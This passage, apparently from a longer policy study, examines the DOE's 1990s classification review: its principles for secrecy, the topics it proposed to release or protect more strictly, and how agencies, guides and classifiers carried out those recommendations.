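The National Research Council wanted DOE to reverse the burden of proof by presuming that information was unclassified and requiring anyone who wanted to keep it secret to justify doing so. The Council thought officials had tried during the Cold War to counter even the remotest threat, with little attention to how secrecy harmed science, public health and democratic debate.

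The Council stated its test in two ways that do not quite match. In one passage, secrecy is justified if there is an identifiable reason to expect damage to national security. In another, the damage must clearly outweigh both the public interest in disclosure and the cost of trying to prevent disclosure. A fact whose release would do slight harm and a lot of good could stay secret under the first version but not the second. The Council's discussion of costs and benefits suggests that it meant the second.

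Under the Review's main rule, officials consider only whether releasing information would pose a real risk to national security. Suppose a measurement would save a foreign weapons programme a few days and American fusion researchers a year. Officials who weighed the harm of release against the benefits would probably release it. Under the Review's rule, they would keep it secret if they thought a few days' help was a real risk, even though the researchers would lose a year.

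In their chapter on weapons, the reviewers advised officials to rely on "seasoned professional judgment" and to "err on the side of protection rather than disclosure" when judging how useful information might be to potential adversaries. At first sight this contradicts the demand that the government justify secrecy, because it resolves doubts in the government's favour.

The two instructions can work together if officials apply them in order. Someone who wants to keep information secret first has to describe how disclosing it would lead to harm, including who would use it and what for. If nobody can do that, DOE should release the information. If the danger is credible but its size is uncertain, the official should err towards protection.

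Requiring the government to show an identifiable risk works less well for weapons than for other subjects, because an expert can imagine a use for almost any technical fact. If any conceivable use counts as an identifiable risk, and every doubt then favours secrecy, the government's burden becomes a formality. DOE would then be applying something close to the strict test that Congress replaced in 1954. The main protection against this is the requirement that information help an adversary "materially" or "significantly", so officials have to take those words seriously.

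Caution about weapons information is reasonable because DOE can later release a secret it kept unnecessarily, but may be unable to recover one it published by mistake. However, unnecessary secrets can also weaken security. DOE's Openness Advisory Panel warned that staff may take the rules less seriously if they think the system covers trivial information. Meserve, Albright and colleagues (1997) also argued in their report on *responsible openness* that guarding too much leaves less money and attention for the most important secrets.

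In practice the reviewers did consider the benefits of disclosure. They described the classification of weapons science as "an act of informed balance", weighing the need to guard knowledge gained from nuclear tests against the advantages of working with scientists around the world and the difficulty of recruiting good people to jobs in which they could not publish. The Department of Energy's 1992 study had also considered benefits, though it said the costs of secrecy should generally be secondary unless the risks and benefits of release were roughly equal. Quist observed that officials elsewhere in government usually weighed the benefits of disclosure too, although the executive order of his time did not require it.

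The Council and the reviewers therefore differed less in practice than on paper. But a rule that leaves out the benefits of disclosure gives officials no reason to record them. A later reviewer might find a note explaining the risk and be unable to tell whether anyone had considered those benefits. The Council's approach was better in this respect, because officials who must show that the damage outweighs the benefits have to record both.

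The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence agencies, rejected the complete elimination of risk as a basis for classification guides, arguing that it encouraged over-classification and restricted the sharing of information (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). The Council had urged DOE to make the same change, from avoiding risk to managing it, 22 years earlier.

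### Leaked secrets and old ones

The reviewers held that a secret can still have value after it has leaked or become old, though they did not say that DOE should ignore leaks or age.

A leak may reach only some adversaries. It may also leave readers unsure whether the information is true, and an official declassification would settle the question. Quist pointed out that confirmation can help a foreign programme by making its scientists more confident in their own results. The National Research Council also distinguished between information that experts can find and understand and information that a less skilled group could use. It concluded that public availability should be an important consideration but should not decide the matter by itself.

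This reasoning can become absurd. Quist repeats a story about a Manhattan Project scientist whom officials summoned to Washington for mentioning a secret physical constant in public. The scientist found the number in the published Smyth Report. The security officer replied that the report gave it in pounds per square inch, but the scientist had used kilograms per square centimetre, and asked, "Why make it easier for the Russians?" An official who keeps a leaked fact secret should be able to say who still does not know it, or who would learn something if the government confirmed it.

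Reviewers must ask a similar question about old information, because adversaries differ in what they can build. A method that no longer interests an advanced nuclear power may be what a less advanced country needs. Meserve and colleagues thought that some of the oldest and simplest weapon designs might be the most attractive to proliferators, and they cited Iraq's enrichment programme to show how experts could misjudge an old technology.

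In June 1991, after the Gulf War, Iraqi officials refused to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency into a military site near Fallujah. The inspectors saw dozens of trucks carrying machinery out of a back gate and followed them. Warning shots forced the inspectors to turn back, but they had already taken photographs. The machinery belonged to a uranium enrichment programme based on an American method from the 1940s.

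The Manhattan Project used this method to help produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The nuclear powers then relied on more efficient methods for over 40 years, and most experts expected any new proliferator to choose one of those. Iraq decided in the early 1980s that the old method best suited its inexperienced engineers. They tried to improve the American design, with mixed results, and went back to the original for some important parts.

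The panel concluded that DOE should carefully review technology that seems obsolete before declassifying it. The Iraqi case supports that advice because experts had judged the method by what an advanced country would choose. But the panel did not explain how Iraq obtained the design, so the case does not show that continued secrecy would have stopped Iraq. Nor does it justify keeping all old technology secret, so a reviewer has to consider which countries or groups might still use a particular technology and whether secrecy would hinder them.

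### Applying the principles to a topic

The reviewers drew a decision chart for applying their principles to Restricted Data, and they wanted the guides on site security to include one too. Quist set out five steps for new National Security Information: define the information, check that the law permits its classification, check that the government controls it, judge the likely damage and record the reason. Combining his steps with the Review's principles gives a sequence of questions that an official could ask about any topic:

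1. What exactly is the information, and which related facts are already public?
2. Does the law allow the government to classify it, and does the government control it?
3. Who could use it to damage national security, and how?
4. How much would it help them, given what they already know or could find out?
5. Can secrecy keep it from them, and for how long?
6. What would the public, science or industry gain from its release?
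7. What reason should the guide record, and what date or event should end the secrecy or prompt another review?

Suppose the topic is the departure time and route of a shipment of nuclear material that arrived safely last month. The information is specific, and the existence of such shipments is public. The government controls the records and may classify them for security reasons. DOE cannot keep the route secret to avoid embarrassment, for example if the driver got lost and arrived three hours late.

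Before a shipment leaves, a thief could use its timetable to plan an attack. The timetable is also easy to protect, because nobody can discover it without a leak. Once the shipment arrives, the thief has missed the opportunity, and Quist reports that the government then generally declassifies such information unless it would reveal a pattern.

That exception matters if the truck leaves at the same hour on the first Monday of every month, because the old timetable would help a thief predict the next journey. DOE would then have an identifiable reason to keep the timetable secret. If only two journeys have followed the same road, the risk is less clear. The reviewers' instruction to err towards protection was for weapons information, so it does not settle this case. For the security of sites and materials, they recommended managing risk, which includes considering other kinds of protection.

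Now suppose a town on the route asks whether the truck passed its school. Safety is at stake, so DOE may withhold the answer only if national security clearly outweighs the town's need to know. If DOE varied the route and departure time of future shipments, the old timetable would be useless to a thief and the department could answer the town.

The guide could then make the time and route secret until delivery, with an exception for any shipment that would reveal a current pattern. It should give the reason for this, so that a classifier who sees a new schedule knows the exception may no longer apply. Declassifying the timetable would not oblige DOE to publish every detail in the file. The Department of Defense (1999) explained in its handbook for writers of classification guides that the government may withhold unclassified information for other reasons, including personal privacy, so DOE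 could release the route but remove the driver's home address.

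## What the reviewers released, kept secret and protected more strictly

The working groups left most secrets about weapon design in place. They proposed releasing mainly related information: how much material the country had produced, which sites had handled it, what the Army had done with its small reactors, and much science that outside researchers had caught up with. They also asked for stronger protection of 137 topics. DOE, often jointly with the Department of Defense, still had to approve these recommendations.

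The public can follow the reviewers' reasoning better on some subjects than on others. DOE published full reports from the groups on materials production and military reactors. Only a summary is available on science and computing, because the Department of Energy's *Report of the Weapon Science Working Group* (1997) is classified.

### How much material the country had

In April 1947 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that the United States had no nuclear weapons available for immediate use. Officials hesitated to write down stockpile numbers, even in Top Secret documents. According to the Department of Energy, their concern faded as the arsenal grew to tens of thousands of weapons, but the numbers stayed secret, as did the totals for plutonium and enriched uranium.

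DOE also protected any figure an outsider might use to work out the totals. It classified the unit cost of weapons, its production plans, the power levels of its reactors and the amounts of material entering its plants. People who wanted to discuss a plant's pollution, or whether the country needed a new plant, often could not get the basic facts.

By 1995 the early shortage of plutonium and enriched uranium had become a large surplus, and the reviewers concluded that the totals no longer needed protection. An outsider might still use plant averages to estimate how much material a weapon contained, but the reviewers thought this mattered little as long as the details of how the weapon used it stayed secret. The National Research Council had also argued that the exact figures would make no difference to a country seeking its first bombs, because American stocks far exceeded anything that country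 could hope to acquire.

O'Leary had already released much of this information. DOE had published the holdings of most of its sites as of December 1993, but not those of Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles weapons. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Nuclear Materials Production Working Group* (1997) describes this as a one-time release, while the reviewers were proposing a lasting policy change.

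The American public needed U.S. stockpile figures to debate nuclear policy, so the Council did not want DOE to hold them back until Russia released its own. The Council also supported an exchange of stockpile data, which the two governments had agreed to make by the end of 1994 but had not made by early 1995.

The reviewers treated the number of weapons differently because it reveals military strength. They wanted the Department of Defense to decide how secret that number should be. Once the military had retired a type of weapon and DOE had taken the last one apart, DOE could release its full record of how fast it had built and dismantled them.

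### Which materials were at which sites

DOE sometimes classified the fact that a site had used a certain material. The rule did not set a minimum concentration, so waste containing only a trace of the material was also classified. DOE had to maintain special burial grounds for this waste and could not discuss it openly with regulators.

The rule had also become stricter, without anyone rewriting it, as laboratories got better at detecting small amounts of material. Waste that had once seemed free of a material was found to contain traces of it, and the guide then required DOE to treat that waste as classified.

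The working group on materials production considered releasing all such associations and consulted weapon designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers worried that the presence of certain materials could reveal important features of a weapon. The group replied that identifying a trace of one substance among the many in a waste stream would take more effort than the information was worth. A foreign analyst would almost have to know already what to look for.

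This argument concerned low concentrations in waste, but the group's new rule went further. DOE would no longer classify the simple association of any material with the weapons programme or with a site. A delivery record could reveal such an association without any chemical analysis. The group reduced the risk by releasing only the fact of an association and keeping further details about certain materials secret.

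As another compromise, the reviewers found that DOE could publish an upper limit on the amount of a hazardous material inside a weapon if it needed to keep the exact quantity secret. People could use the limit to estimate the environmental effects of an accident. Similarly, for sailors who worked or slept near warheads, DOE already allowed the release of a single figure for the radiation dose at a given distance. A more detailed map of the radiation might reveal which way the warhead pointed, so the reviewers would release the map only if DOE had first declassified the warhead's orientation.

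### The Army's retired reactors

The Army Nuclear Power Program built small and medium-sized power plants for remote areas, including a mobile one that supplied emergency electricity to the Panama Canal. Most information about the program was already public. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Military Reactors Working Group* (1997) explains why the rest had stayed secret. Officials had feared that details of the Army's reactors would reveal something about the Navy's, which were still in service. They had also classified the locations and purposes of the Army's reactors, partly for site security and partly because of "political sensitivity".

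By the time of the Review, the Army had no such plants in use or under development. The Navy concluded that releasing the information was unlikely to reveal anything significant about its own reactors, and the Army agreed to complete declassification. The working group found no remaining reason for secrecy, so it recommended releasing everything, including plant details, photographs, maps, budgets and schedules.

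This was an easy case because the two services with the most to lose agreed. The political reason for secrecy was also weak, since the Review's principles barred keeping information secret merely to prevent embarrassment.

Spacecraft reactors were a harder case because the military might still want them. The existing guide protected "key information", defined as information that was innovative and either permitted a significant technical advance or solved a significant technical problem. The working group noticed that almost nothing would meet a strict reading of this definition, and the guide's individual topics only referred the classifier back to it. A careful classifier could therefore release information that the guide's writers had meant to protect.

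The group recommended refining the definition as the technology developed and continuing to protect certain fuels and reactor designs. It also proposed that when a secret mission used an unclassified power source, the government should classify the mission but not the power source. Otherwise, a civilian space programme might lose access to a generator because a military satellite had once carried one.

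### General science and computer codes

Weapons scientists need to know how materials behave at very high temperatures and pressures, including how strongly they absorb radiation. Astrophysicists and fusion researchers study this too. Open research in these fields had grown for 40 years, and the reviewers thought DOE could do more with a limited budget by working with outside scientists.

The reviewers recommended releasing this kind of data for most elements but keeping more of it secret for the heaviest, including uranium and plutonium. Secret data that scientists used in weapon calculations would stay secret whatever the element.

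For laboratory experiments, the reviewers considered how closely the apparatus resembled a weapon. DOE could leave an experiment unclassified if it differed enough from a weapon in size, shape, material or source of energy, and if its proportions did not reveal a design.

DOE needed a new approach to classifying computer codes, the programs that simulate physical systems. It had written its policy when only the weapons laboratories had huge computers and advanced simulations. By 1995 many research centres had comparable ones, so a program's sophistication was no longer evidence that it contained a secret. Outside researchers could also help check and improve weapon designers' methods.

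Under the new rule, DOE would classify a new code if it contained weapon design information or secret data on materials, if scientists had adjusted it to match nuclear tests or other secret experiments, or if it used certain methods developed for weapons.

Under the reviewers' rule, a short program that a student could follow is secret if it includes a correction that a weapons laboratory worked out from a secret test. A program that simulates an exploding star on one of the world's largest computers is open if its author wrote it entirely from published physics. An official who judged programs by their sophistication might release the first and would worry about the second.

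The reviewers did not apply this rule to old codes, which would all stay classified. Two programs with the same content could therefore be classified differently because of their age. The public summary does not explain this exception. Perhaps scientists had adjusted the old codes to fit test results for so long that nobody could easily separate the secret parts.

### What the reviewers refused to release

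The results of nuclear tests, which other countries would find hard to discover for themselves, were among the secrets the reviewers most wanted to keep. The reviewers also wanted to protect how scientists used those results to check their models.

This is why the origin of a number could matter more than the number itself. A physicist could publish a calculated property of a common metal while DOE kept its own figure for the same property secret. Similarly, a bakery might start with a published table of baking times and correct its own copy after thousands of trial loaves. A rival who saw the corrected copy could learn what the bakery had learned from its trials.

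The Council had asked DOE to reconsider the classification of the explosive yields of tests since 1962. It thought the yields were extremely unlikely to help anyone design a weapon, but seismologists could use them to calibrate the instruments that detect other countries' tests. The reviewers did not respond to this proposal in their public chapter on weapons.

The reviewers also declined to release the total inventory of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the yield of some weapons. Officials had originally kept the figure secret to hide tritium's role in weapons. After declassifying that role, they kept the figure secret because someone might use it to estimate the average amount in a weapon, which might help a country develop such weapons with fewer tests.

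The reviewers had accepted a similar risk for plutonium and enriched uranium, and the country had far more tritium than it needed as well. But half of any tritium stock decays in about 12 years, and the United States had not made any since 1988. Anyone who knew the size of the stock in one year could predict it for any later year and, with an estimate of what the weapons needed, work out roughly when the country would run short.

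DOE was working on two ways to resume production, but either might fail. The steering group said it was "not comfortable" recommending release at that time. The group had identified a real danger, but its wording was vague for reviewers who wanted secrecy to rest on judgements that could be explained. It could have made its decision more useful by naming an event that would prompt another review, such as the start of new production.

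DOE could release more about how it handled tritium than about how much it had. Its weapons guides classified nearly all tritium processing at production sites, but its guides for fusion research left much of the same subject unclassified. Designers of ITER, an international fusion reactor, had asked for data from the weapons programme but often faced delays or restrictions. The working group recommended releasing most of the processing information, since much of it was already public and the established nuclear powers could easily get the rest. It excluded details that would reveal how weapons used tritium and some advanced methods of extracting it.

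The secrecy rules for uranium enrichment changed less. The working group wanted to keep protecting the "core technologies", meaning the features that make a process practical or efficient. But it asked DOE to publish a general definition of the term so people could understand what was secret and why. It praised DOE's practice of leaving a new enrichment method unclassified until there was evidence that it could produce useful quantities. This practice let laboratories publish early research, and DOE avoided giving credibility to ideas that might never work by classifying them.

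### High fences around narrow areas

Some public comments had called for "high fences" around the most sensitive information, and Aftergood describes the resulting strategy as "high fences around narrow areas". An agency that keeps less information secret can protect it more carefully.

The strategy had become more practical because the weapons complex and the stockpile were shrinking, so fewer people needed access to nuclear secrets. The reviewers listed 137 topics for extra protection. The list is classified, but some of the topics concerned the design and theory of nuclear warheads, and others concerned the features that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon.

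For these topics, the reviewers wanted fuller background investigations, stricter proof that a person needed the information for official duties, and stronger physical security. At the time, some Defense Department staff could see most of this material with a clearance based on a National Agency Check, a basic search of government records.

The reviewers discussed two ways to provide the extra protection but did not choose between them. DOE could create a new marking, "CRIT", with its own rules. This would work only if other agencies, especially the Department of Defense, recognised the marking and followed the rules. Alternatively, DOE could raise the material to Top Secret. Procedures for that level already existed but would be burdensome, particularly for work on computers.

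Under either choice, DOE would have had to guard old documents closely until someone had reviewed and re-marked them. The reviewers also worried that staff might become careless with secrets that did not receive the new protection, so they insisted that existing safeguards for those secrets should not weaken.

A later interagency group rejected the Top Secret option as too expensive. The Department of Energy says it followed another of the Review's recommendations in December 2000, when it raised some important weapons information from Confidential to Secret.

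### A smaller role for UCNI

The reviewers wanted DOE to use UCNI, its label for unclassified nuclear information that the public may not see, much less. DOE applied the label to information about security, materials production, power production and weapons. Staff had trouble distinguishing it from classification. UCNI covered information whose release could have a "significant adverse effect" on public safety or security, which sounds much like the "serious damage" that defines Secret information.

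The UCNI label was useful when DOE had to share sensitive information with people who had no security clearance, such as police officers and firefighters who might need the layout of a plant. It was much less useful for plutonium extraction, since the Atomic Energy Commission had declassified nearly all of it in the 1950s. The reviewers thought that labelling later developments UCNI did little to prevent the spread of weapons and sometimes kept clean-up technology from people who could use it.

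The reviewers recommended limiting Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) to information about physical security and nuclear safeguards, the measures that prevent theft and sabotage of nuclear material. They estimated that this would reduce the number of documents marked UCNI by 80 per cent. They did not publish the calculation, and the Department of Energy has withheld its *Report of the Safeguards and Security Working Group* (1997) as Official Use Only, another label for restricting unclassified information.

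The Council doubted that DOE needed UCNI at all. None of the studies it received contained figures showing that classifying security information about facilities would be impractical. The Council asked DOE to examine the cost of classifying this information and the option of dropping special controls altogether.

The reviewers warned DOE not to treat UCNI as a milder form of classification. Foreign citizens working for a government subcontractor, for instance, could see UCNI when preparing a bid. The reviewers did not expect such controls to delay a determined adversary. They argued that DOE should keep information classified if national security required withholding it.

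Most of the information that lost the UCNI label would have to be either classified or released. In uranium processing, the reviewers wanted to classify the few truly sensitive processes again, which would require a change in the law, and release everything else. If 80 per cent of UCNI documents had lost the label, therefore, not all of them would have become public.

Keeping UCNI for security information was consistent with the warning, at least where people without clearances needed the information. A fire brigade could not use a classified floor plan, but anyone could ask for a copy if DOE removed every restriction. UCNI's weak protection was better than none, provided that DOE did not rely on it to stop a capable spy.

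### How many recommendations were there?

Published accounts give very different totals for the Review's proposed releases. Even Aftergood's figures vary, from "hundreds" of categories in 2008 to "dozens" in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Government Secrecy* (2009) and "hundreds" again in a 2016 article for the Federation.

| Figure | Where it appears | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
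| 62 | The Review's final report | Topics recommended for declassification |
| 73 | DOE's annual report for 1999 | Technical declassification recommendations |
| 72 | DOE's annual report for 2000 | The same recommendations, after a correction |
| "Dozens" | Aftergood in 2009 | Obsolete categories that the Review eliminated |
| "Hundreds" | Aftergood in 2008 and 2016 | Categories that the reviewers wanted to declassify |

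DOE said in a footnote that 73 was an error, which explains the difference between 72 and 73. The gap between 62 and 72 is harder to explain. DOE may have divided some topics into separate recommendations when it began to act on them, or added others from elsewhere. It cannot simply have added all 21 items from the separate naval review, since that would have made 83.

Counts of the Department of Energy's declassification decisions are likely to differ because of the units the department uses. *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) explains that one declassification action may contain a single topic but usually contains several. Two people could therefore count the same decisions accurately and get different totals if one counted actions and the other counted topics.

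"Hundreds" might refer to individual entries in the guides. The military reactors group started with 337 entries, of which 189 were already unclassified, leaving 148 to examine. Its proposal to release everything about the Army programme could count as one recommendation or as many entries. The rule on materials and sites would likewise have changed entries in several guides.

The 62 topics were probably broader than single entries. Aftergood reports that the groups reviewed thousands of topics. Even if that meant only 2,000, 62 would be about 3 per cent, a small share for proposals that covered a whole reactor programme and data on most chemical elements. Aftergood's "dozens" fits either 62 or 72, though he may have counted only the releases that DOE had carried out by then.

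The Department of Energy's *Summary of Proposed Topics for Declassification* (1997) could settle the matter, but that list is classified, and Aftergood does not explain how he reached his figures. Without seeing the list, nobody outside the government can tell whether the 137 topics marked for stronger protection covered more information than the 62 marked for release, because some topics may have been much broader than others.

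## From recommendation to revised guide

The reviewers could only recommend releasing a topic. DOE counted 72 technical recommendations for declassification. It had to approve each one, often with the agreement of other agencies, and then rewrite the guides that classifiers use.

Suppose DOE has classified the number of parking spaces at a weapons plant, and the reviewers recommend releasing it because anyone can count the spaces from a nearby hill. If a contract for repainting the lines gives the number, the plant's classifier must still mark it Confidential until DOE changes the classification guide.

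### The approval chain

The officials who ran DOE's classification programme made the first decision on the Review's recommendations. DOE could release Restricted Data without another agency's consent, but it still put the recommendations through an interagency review. Releasing Formerly Restricted Data required the consent of the Department of Defense, and that category included most of the topics on turning a nuclear device into a safe and usable weapon.

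The Department of Energy noted in the Review's report that a change then usually had to pass from the general policy guide down to the local guides before it affected working practice. In the parking example, DOE might promptly revise the programme guide on weapons production but leave the plant's own guide out of date.

By August 1997, other agencies had agreed to some of the recommendations. DOE's Openness Advisory Panel advised the department to start rewriting guides for the agreed items at once rather than wait for agreement on the rest. Meserve and colleagues argued that the new policy would bring no benefit until the guides changed. The panel also wanted DOE to keep pressing for decisions on the disputed items, and to revise the guides again if the reviewers' proposals were accepted.

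Under this approach, DOE might have to revise the same guide twice, and classifiers would have to learn two new versions. But a guide may contain dozens of topics, and without this approach one disputed topic could delay the rest. The panel was not a fully independent judge of the Review, since Narath was a panel member, and it said it lacked the expertise to re-examine the technical conclusions. Its advice on timing was sound even if some of those conclusions were wrong.

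The panel also warned that classification work was short of money. DOE's field offices controlled their own budgets and followed the priorities of the weapons and clean-up programmes that funded them, so an order from headquarters to do classification work was an "unfunded mandate". Most field offices had submitted plans for a large review of old documents, for example, but only a few had found the money to begin in earnest. Budget cuts had also left headquarters with 26 staff who could declassify documents containing Restricted Data, down from 35.

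### The position at the end of 2000

In its annual report for 2000, the Department of Energy gave the status of all 72 recommendations.

| Status at the end of 2000 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declassification fully implemented | 45 | 62.5% |
| New rule approved, revised guide not yet published | 18 | 25.0% |
| Interagency review continuing | 5 | 6.9% |
| Cancelled or removed | 4 | 5.6% |

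The government had approved 63 of the 72 recommendations, so the reviewers seem to have judged fairly well what other agencies would accept. But nearly six years after the Review began, and almost four after its final report, DOE still had 23 recommendations to finish.

Publishing the guides had become a bigger obstacle than reaching agreement. DOE listed only three declassifications from the Review as approved during 2000. If each counts as one recommendation, DOE had approved at least 15 of the 18 unpublished changes before that year began, and classifiers had waited a year or more for rules that were no longer in dispute.

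One of the three releases DOE approved in 2000 covered the scientific principles of shielding against X-rays. DOE explained that much of this information was so well known that private companies advertised their expertise on the internet. Secrecy was probably protecting little by then, but DOE did not approve the release until September, more than five years after the Review began.

Most of the progress came earlier. DOE's chart of declassification actions since the 1940s peaks in 1998, and the department attributes that year's increase to the Review. The peak came a year after the panel advised DOE to start rewriting guides, but the timing alone does not show that DOE was following that advice. In 2000 DOE issued five new guides and revised 14 others because of policy changes, a heavy load for a department with about 50 headquarters guides.

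The recommendations varied so much in breadth that the 45 completed ones may cover much more or much less than 62.5 per cent of the information the reviewers wanted to release. The tally also excludes the proposals to strengthen protection or change the law, and DOE did not identify the four recommendations it had cancelled or removed.

The public can no longer follow the remaining 23 recommendations through the annual report. The Department of Energy dropped the requirement to produce one in 2018, explaining that it had received only one request for the report since 1997. Anyone can file a Freedom of Information Act request to find out what happened to the recommendations.

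### The Defense Department's veto

The Department of Defense blocked some of the proposals, including the release of locations where the United States had once kept nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These locations were Formerly Restricted Data, so DOE could not release them on its own. The Act lets the President settle such disagreements, but a Secretary of Energy might hesitate to take a dispute about former weapons storage sites to the White House.

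DOE had more freedom to decide a similar question about its own sites. Under its current rule, *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* in the Code of Federal Regulations, DOE presumes that the simple presence of any material at one of its sites is unclassified, as the reviewers had recommended. It also presumes that specific weapon deployments are classified.

The Department of Defense's *Formerly Restricted Data Declassification Working Group* (2016), a briefing from two decades after the Review, describes how the two departments made joint decisions. A working group discussed each request, sometimes at several meetings, and might consult others, such as treaty experts. The proposal then went in turn to the Pentagon's offices for acquisition, policy and intelligence, to the Joint Staff, and back to the acquisition office for signature. DOE put it through a similar process before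 signing.

This typically took four to five months. Any senior civilian official, general or admiral could stop a proposal by objecting, and the briefing includes no step for taking a dispute to the President. By October 2016, a third of the working group's requests had been approved, a third had been declined and a third were pending. The declined requests included one from DOE itself, about the power source of a new bomb.

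Withholding one fact can keep much of a document closed. In *Transforming Classification* (2014), staff at the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes government records, complained that agencies often answered historians' requests with heavily cut documents because of Formerly Restricted Data. They wanted reviewers to be able to consider old overseas weapon locations case by case.

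The Department of Defense later relaxed the rule, and by March 2016 it had agreed to release the fact that a retired weapon had once been at a closed site in the United States or its territories. Officials at the National Declassification Center, which processes historical records, said they had repeatedly found such facts in files and had been unable to release the documents promptly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Secrecy Policy Relaxed, a Bit*.

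Most overseas locations stayed secret. Officials could acknowledge that weapons had been in Germany and the United Kingdom, but not name the sites. The two departments had also disclosed that weapons were on Okinawa at some point before 1972, when the island returned to Japanese rule. The Department of Defense was working with the State Department on agreements with other countries, some of them still in force.

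Such an agreement is a serious reason for secrecy, and the Review's principles required DOE to honour international commitments. But it justifies secrecy only about the countries it covers. A historian asking about a country with no agreement should get an answer unless officials can identify some other risk.

The Department of Defense has also vetoed the release of a type of information that the government had already begun to publish. The two departments first declassified the current size of the nuclear stockpile in 2010 and published figures for several later years. In October 2018 the Federation of American Scientists asked for the latest total. DOE did not object, but the Department of Defense did, and the government refused the request, according to the federation's *Trump Demotes DNI to Empower AG Barr*.

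The Department of Defense needs a say in these decisions because it knows more than DOE about how an adversary might use military information. The reviewers even wanted it alone to decide how secret the number of weapons should be. The joint procedure is weak because a single objection can end the matter. The departments could instead require the objector to give written reasons and send the case to a more senior official by a fixed date.

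### The Top Secret proposal

The reviewers had suggested moving the most sensitive weapons information to Top Secret as one way to protect the 137 topics on their list. A second interagency group considered doing this for design information that was then Confidential or Secret. It weighed the benefit to national security against the expected increase in security costs and decided the change would be too expensive. It recommended stricter need-to-know controls for a small subset of the information instead.

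This did not necessarily weaken protection. Quist's calculations had suggested that the risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people know a secret. If 200 people have access to a Secret document and only 20 of them need it, removing the other 180 may reduce the risk more than giving all 200 better safes. But DOE's annual report does not give the group's cost estimate or the size of the subset, so outsiders cannot judge whether the saving justified leaving the rest of the information at its existing level.

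The second group's advice was consistent with the more modest upgrade, from Confidential to Secret, that DOE made in December 2000. When DOE is slow to publish an upgrade, staff keep giving sensitive documents protection that DOE has already decided is inadequate, whereas a delayed release makes people wait longer for information that would do little harm.

### Changes that needed Congress

DOE could not carry out two of the Review's main proposals by rewriting its guides, because Congress had written the existing rules into the Atomic Energy Act.

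The first proposal would have ended the "born classified" rule by changing the opening of the Act's definition of Restricted Data from "all data concerning" to "all data designated by the Secretary of Energy concerning". Information would then have become secret only after an official decision. The reviewers thought the strict rule had made sense when nobody knew where nuclear research would lead, but that four decades of work had removed much of the uncertainty. By then, DOE staff also had detailed guides on what to classify.

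One objection to ending the rule is that a dangerous discovery could circulate before the Secretary designated it as secret. The reviewers also asked Congress for the power to reclassify released information, which might have helped in some cases, though not if an adversary had already read it. The 1992 study and the National Research Council had also recommended ending the rule. The Openness Advisory Panel agreed but advised DOE to support the change only "at an appropriate time".

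Congress has not made the change. The Act's *Definitions* section in the U.S. Code still reads "all data concerning", although Congress has amended other parts of it, most recently in July 2024.

DOE's own regulations have moved some way towards the proposal. Under the current rule, an official considers both the risks and the public benefits of publication when deciding whether new information is Restricted Data. The official may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need for classification. This is the opposite of the reviewers' advice to err on the side of protection for weapons information. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify information that a private person has produced without a government contract, and DOE must then publish a notice.

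These regulations are easier to undo than a change in the law, because DOE could replace them without asking Congress. The instruction about doubt applies only when an official first decides whether to classify something, so it does not remove old topics from the guides.

The second proposal would have abolished Formerly Restricted Data. DOE and the Department of Defense would have sorted its topics, classifying some as Restricted Data and the rest as National Security Information. The Department of Defense would then have made classification decisions about the military use of weapons alone, after considering the effects on DOE.

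This would have brought the information on weapon locations under the presidential order on National Security Information, which required agencies to declassify most historically valuable records automatically after 25 years. Formerly Restricted Data was exempt from that requirement. The order also let people appeal to an interagency panel, which had overturned classification in most of the documents it considered, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The change would not by itself have opened the files, because it was the Department of Defense that refused to release them.

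Formerly Restricted Data still exists as a category. *The Public Health and Welfare*, the U.S. Code title that contains the Act, still requires the two departments to decide jointly. In January 2013 Congress allowed them to move weapon-design information from Formerly Restricted Data back to Restricted Data when the reasons for moving it out no longer applied. This change resembles half of the sorting the reviewers had proposed, but it omits the half that would have made more information eligible for automatic release. DOE did not add the change to its regulations until December 2018.

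### From the guide to the classifier

After DOE publishes a revised guide, classifiers have to learn what has changed. As of 2000, new classifiers attended training that lasted from half a day to 14 weeks, depending on their duties. They then took a general test of DOE policy and a practical test on the guides they would use. Their certification lasted three years, after which they had to pass another practical test.

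A classifier who passed in December 1999 might not take another test until December 2002. If DOE revised a guide in January 2000, nearly three years could pass before a test revealed that the classifier was still applying the old topic. Sending everyone who used the guide a short notice about each change would reduce this risk and take little effort.

DOE's classification office certified 84 people in 2000 and recertified 79. The department and its contractors had about 5,000 classifiers in the mid-1990s, and testing that many every three years would require almost 1,700 tests a year. Either the number of classifiers had fallen sharply or, more likely, field offices and contractors tested most of them.

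Inspectors from headquarters also visited field offices, generally every two years. In 2000 they visited four offices, conducted 177 interviews and examined about 1,600 documents. They found 32 deficiencies, and guidance was one of the three areas with the most. DOE did not say how many involved outdated guides, but such inspections are a good opportunity to find them.

Old markings can also keep an old rule in use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, a classifier may rely on the markings in an earlier document to classify a new one, but must use a guide or an official bulletin to lower the level. This prevents people from weakening protection because of someone else's mistake. But a classifier who copies a marking from a ten-year-old report may never notice that DOE has since released the fact. The same regulations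 require other agencies to check their own nuclear guides against DOE's only once every five years.

DOE's experience suggests several signs that officials have approved a revision but classifiers are not yet applying it:

- The current edition of the guide is older than the decision to change it.
- The programme guide contains the new topic, but a local guide or another agency's guide still contains the old one.
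- Many of the people who use the guide last took a test on it before it changed.
- Authors of new documents cite an old report, not the revised guide, as the reason for a marking.
- Inspectors who check recent documents find the released fact marked as secret, or newly protected information marked at its old level.
- Agencies still black out the released fact when they answer requests from the public.
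- A field office has a plan for revising its guides but has not assigned staff or money to the work.

Checking recent documents is the most direct test, because it shows what classifiers are doing regardless of what is written in the guides. In the parking example, an inspector could check the plant's last ten maintenance contracts to see whether anyone had marked the number of spaces Confidential.

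## Mistaken releases and the difficulty of reversing them

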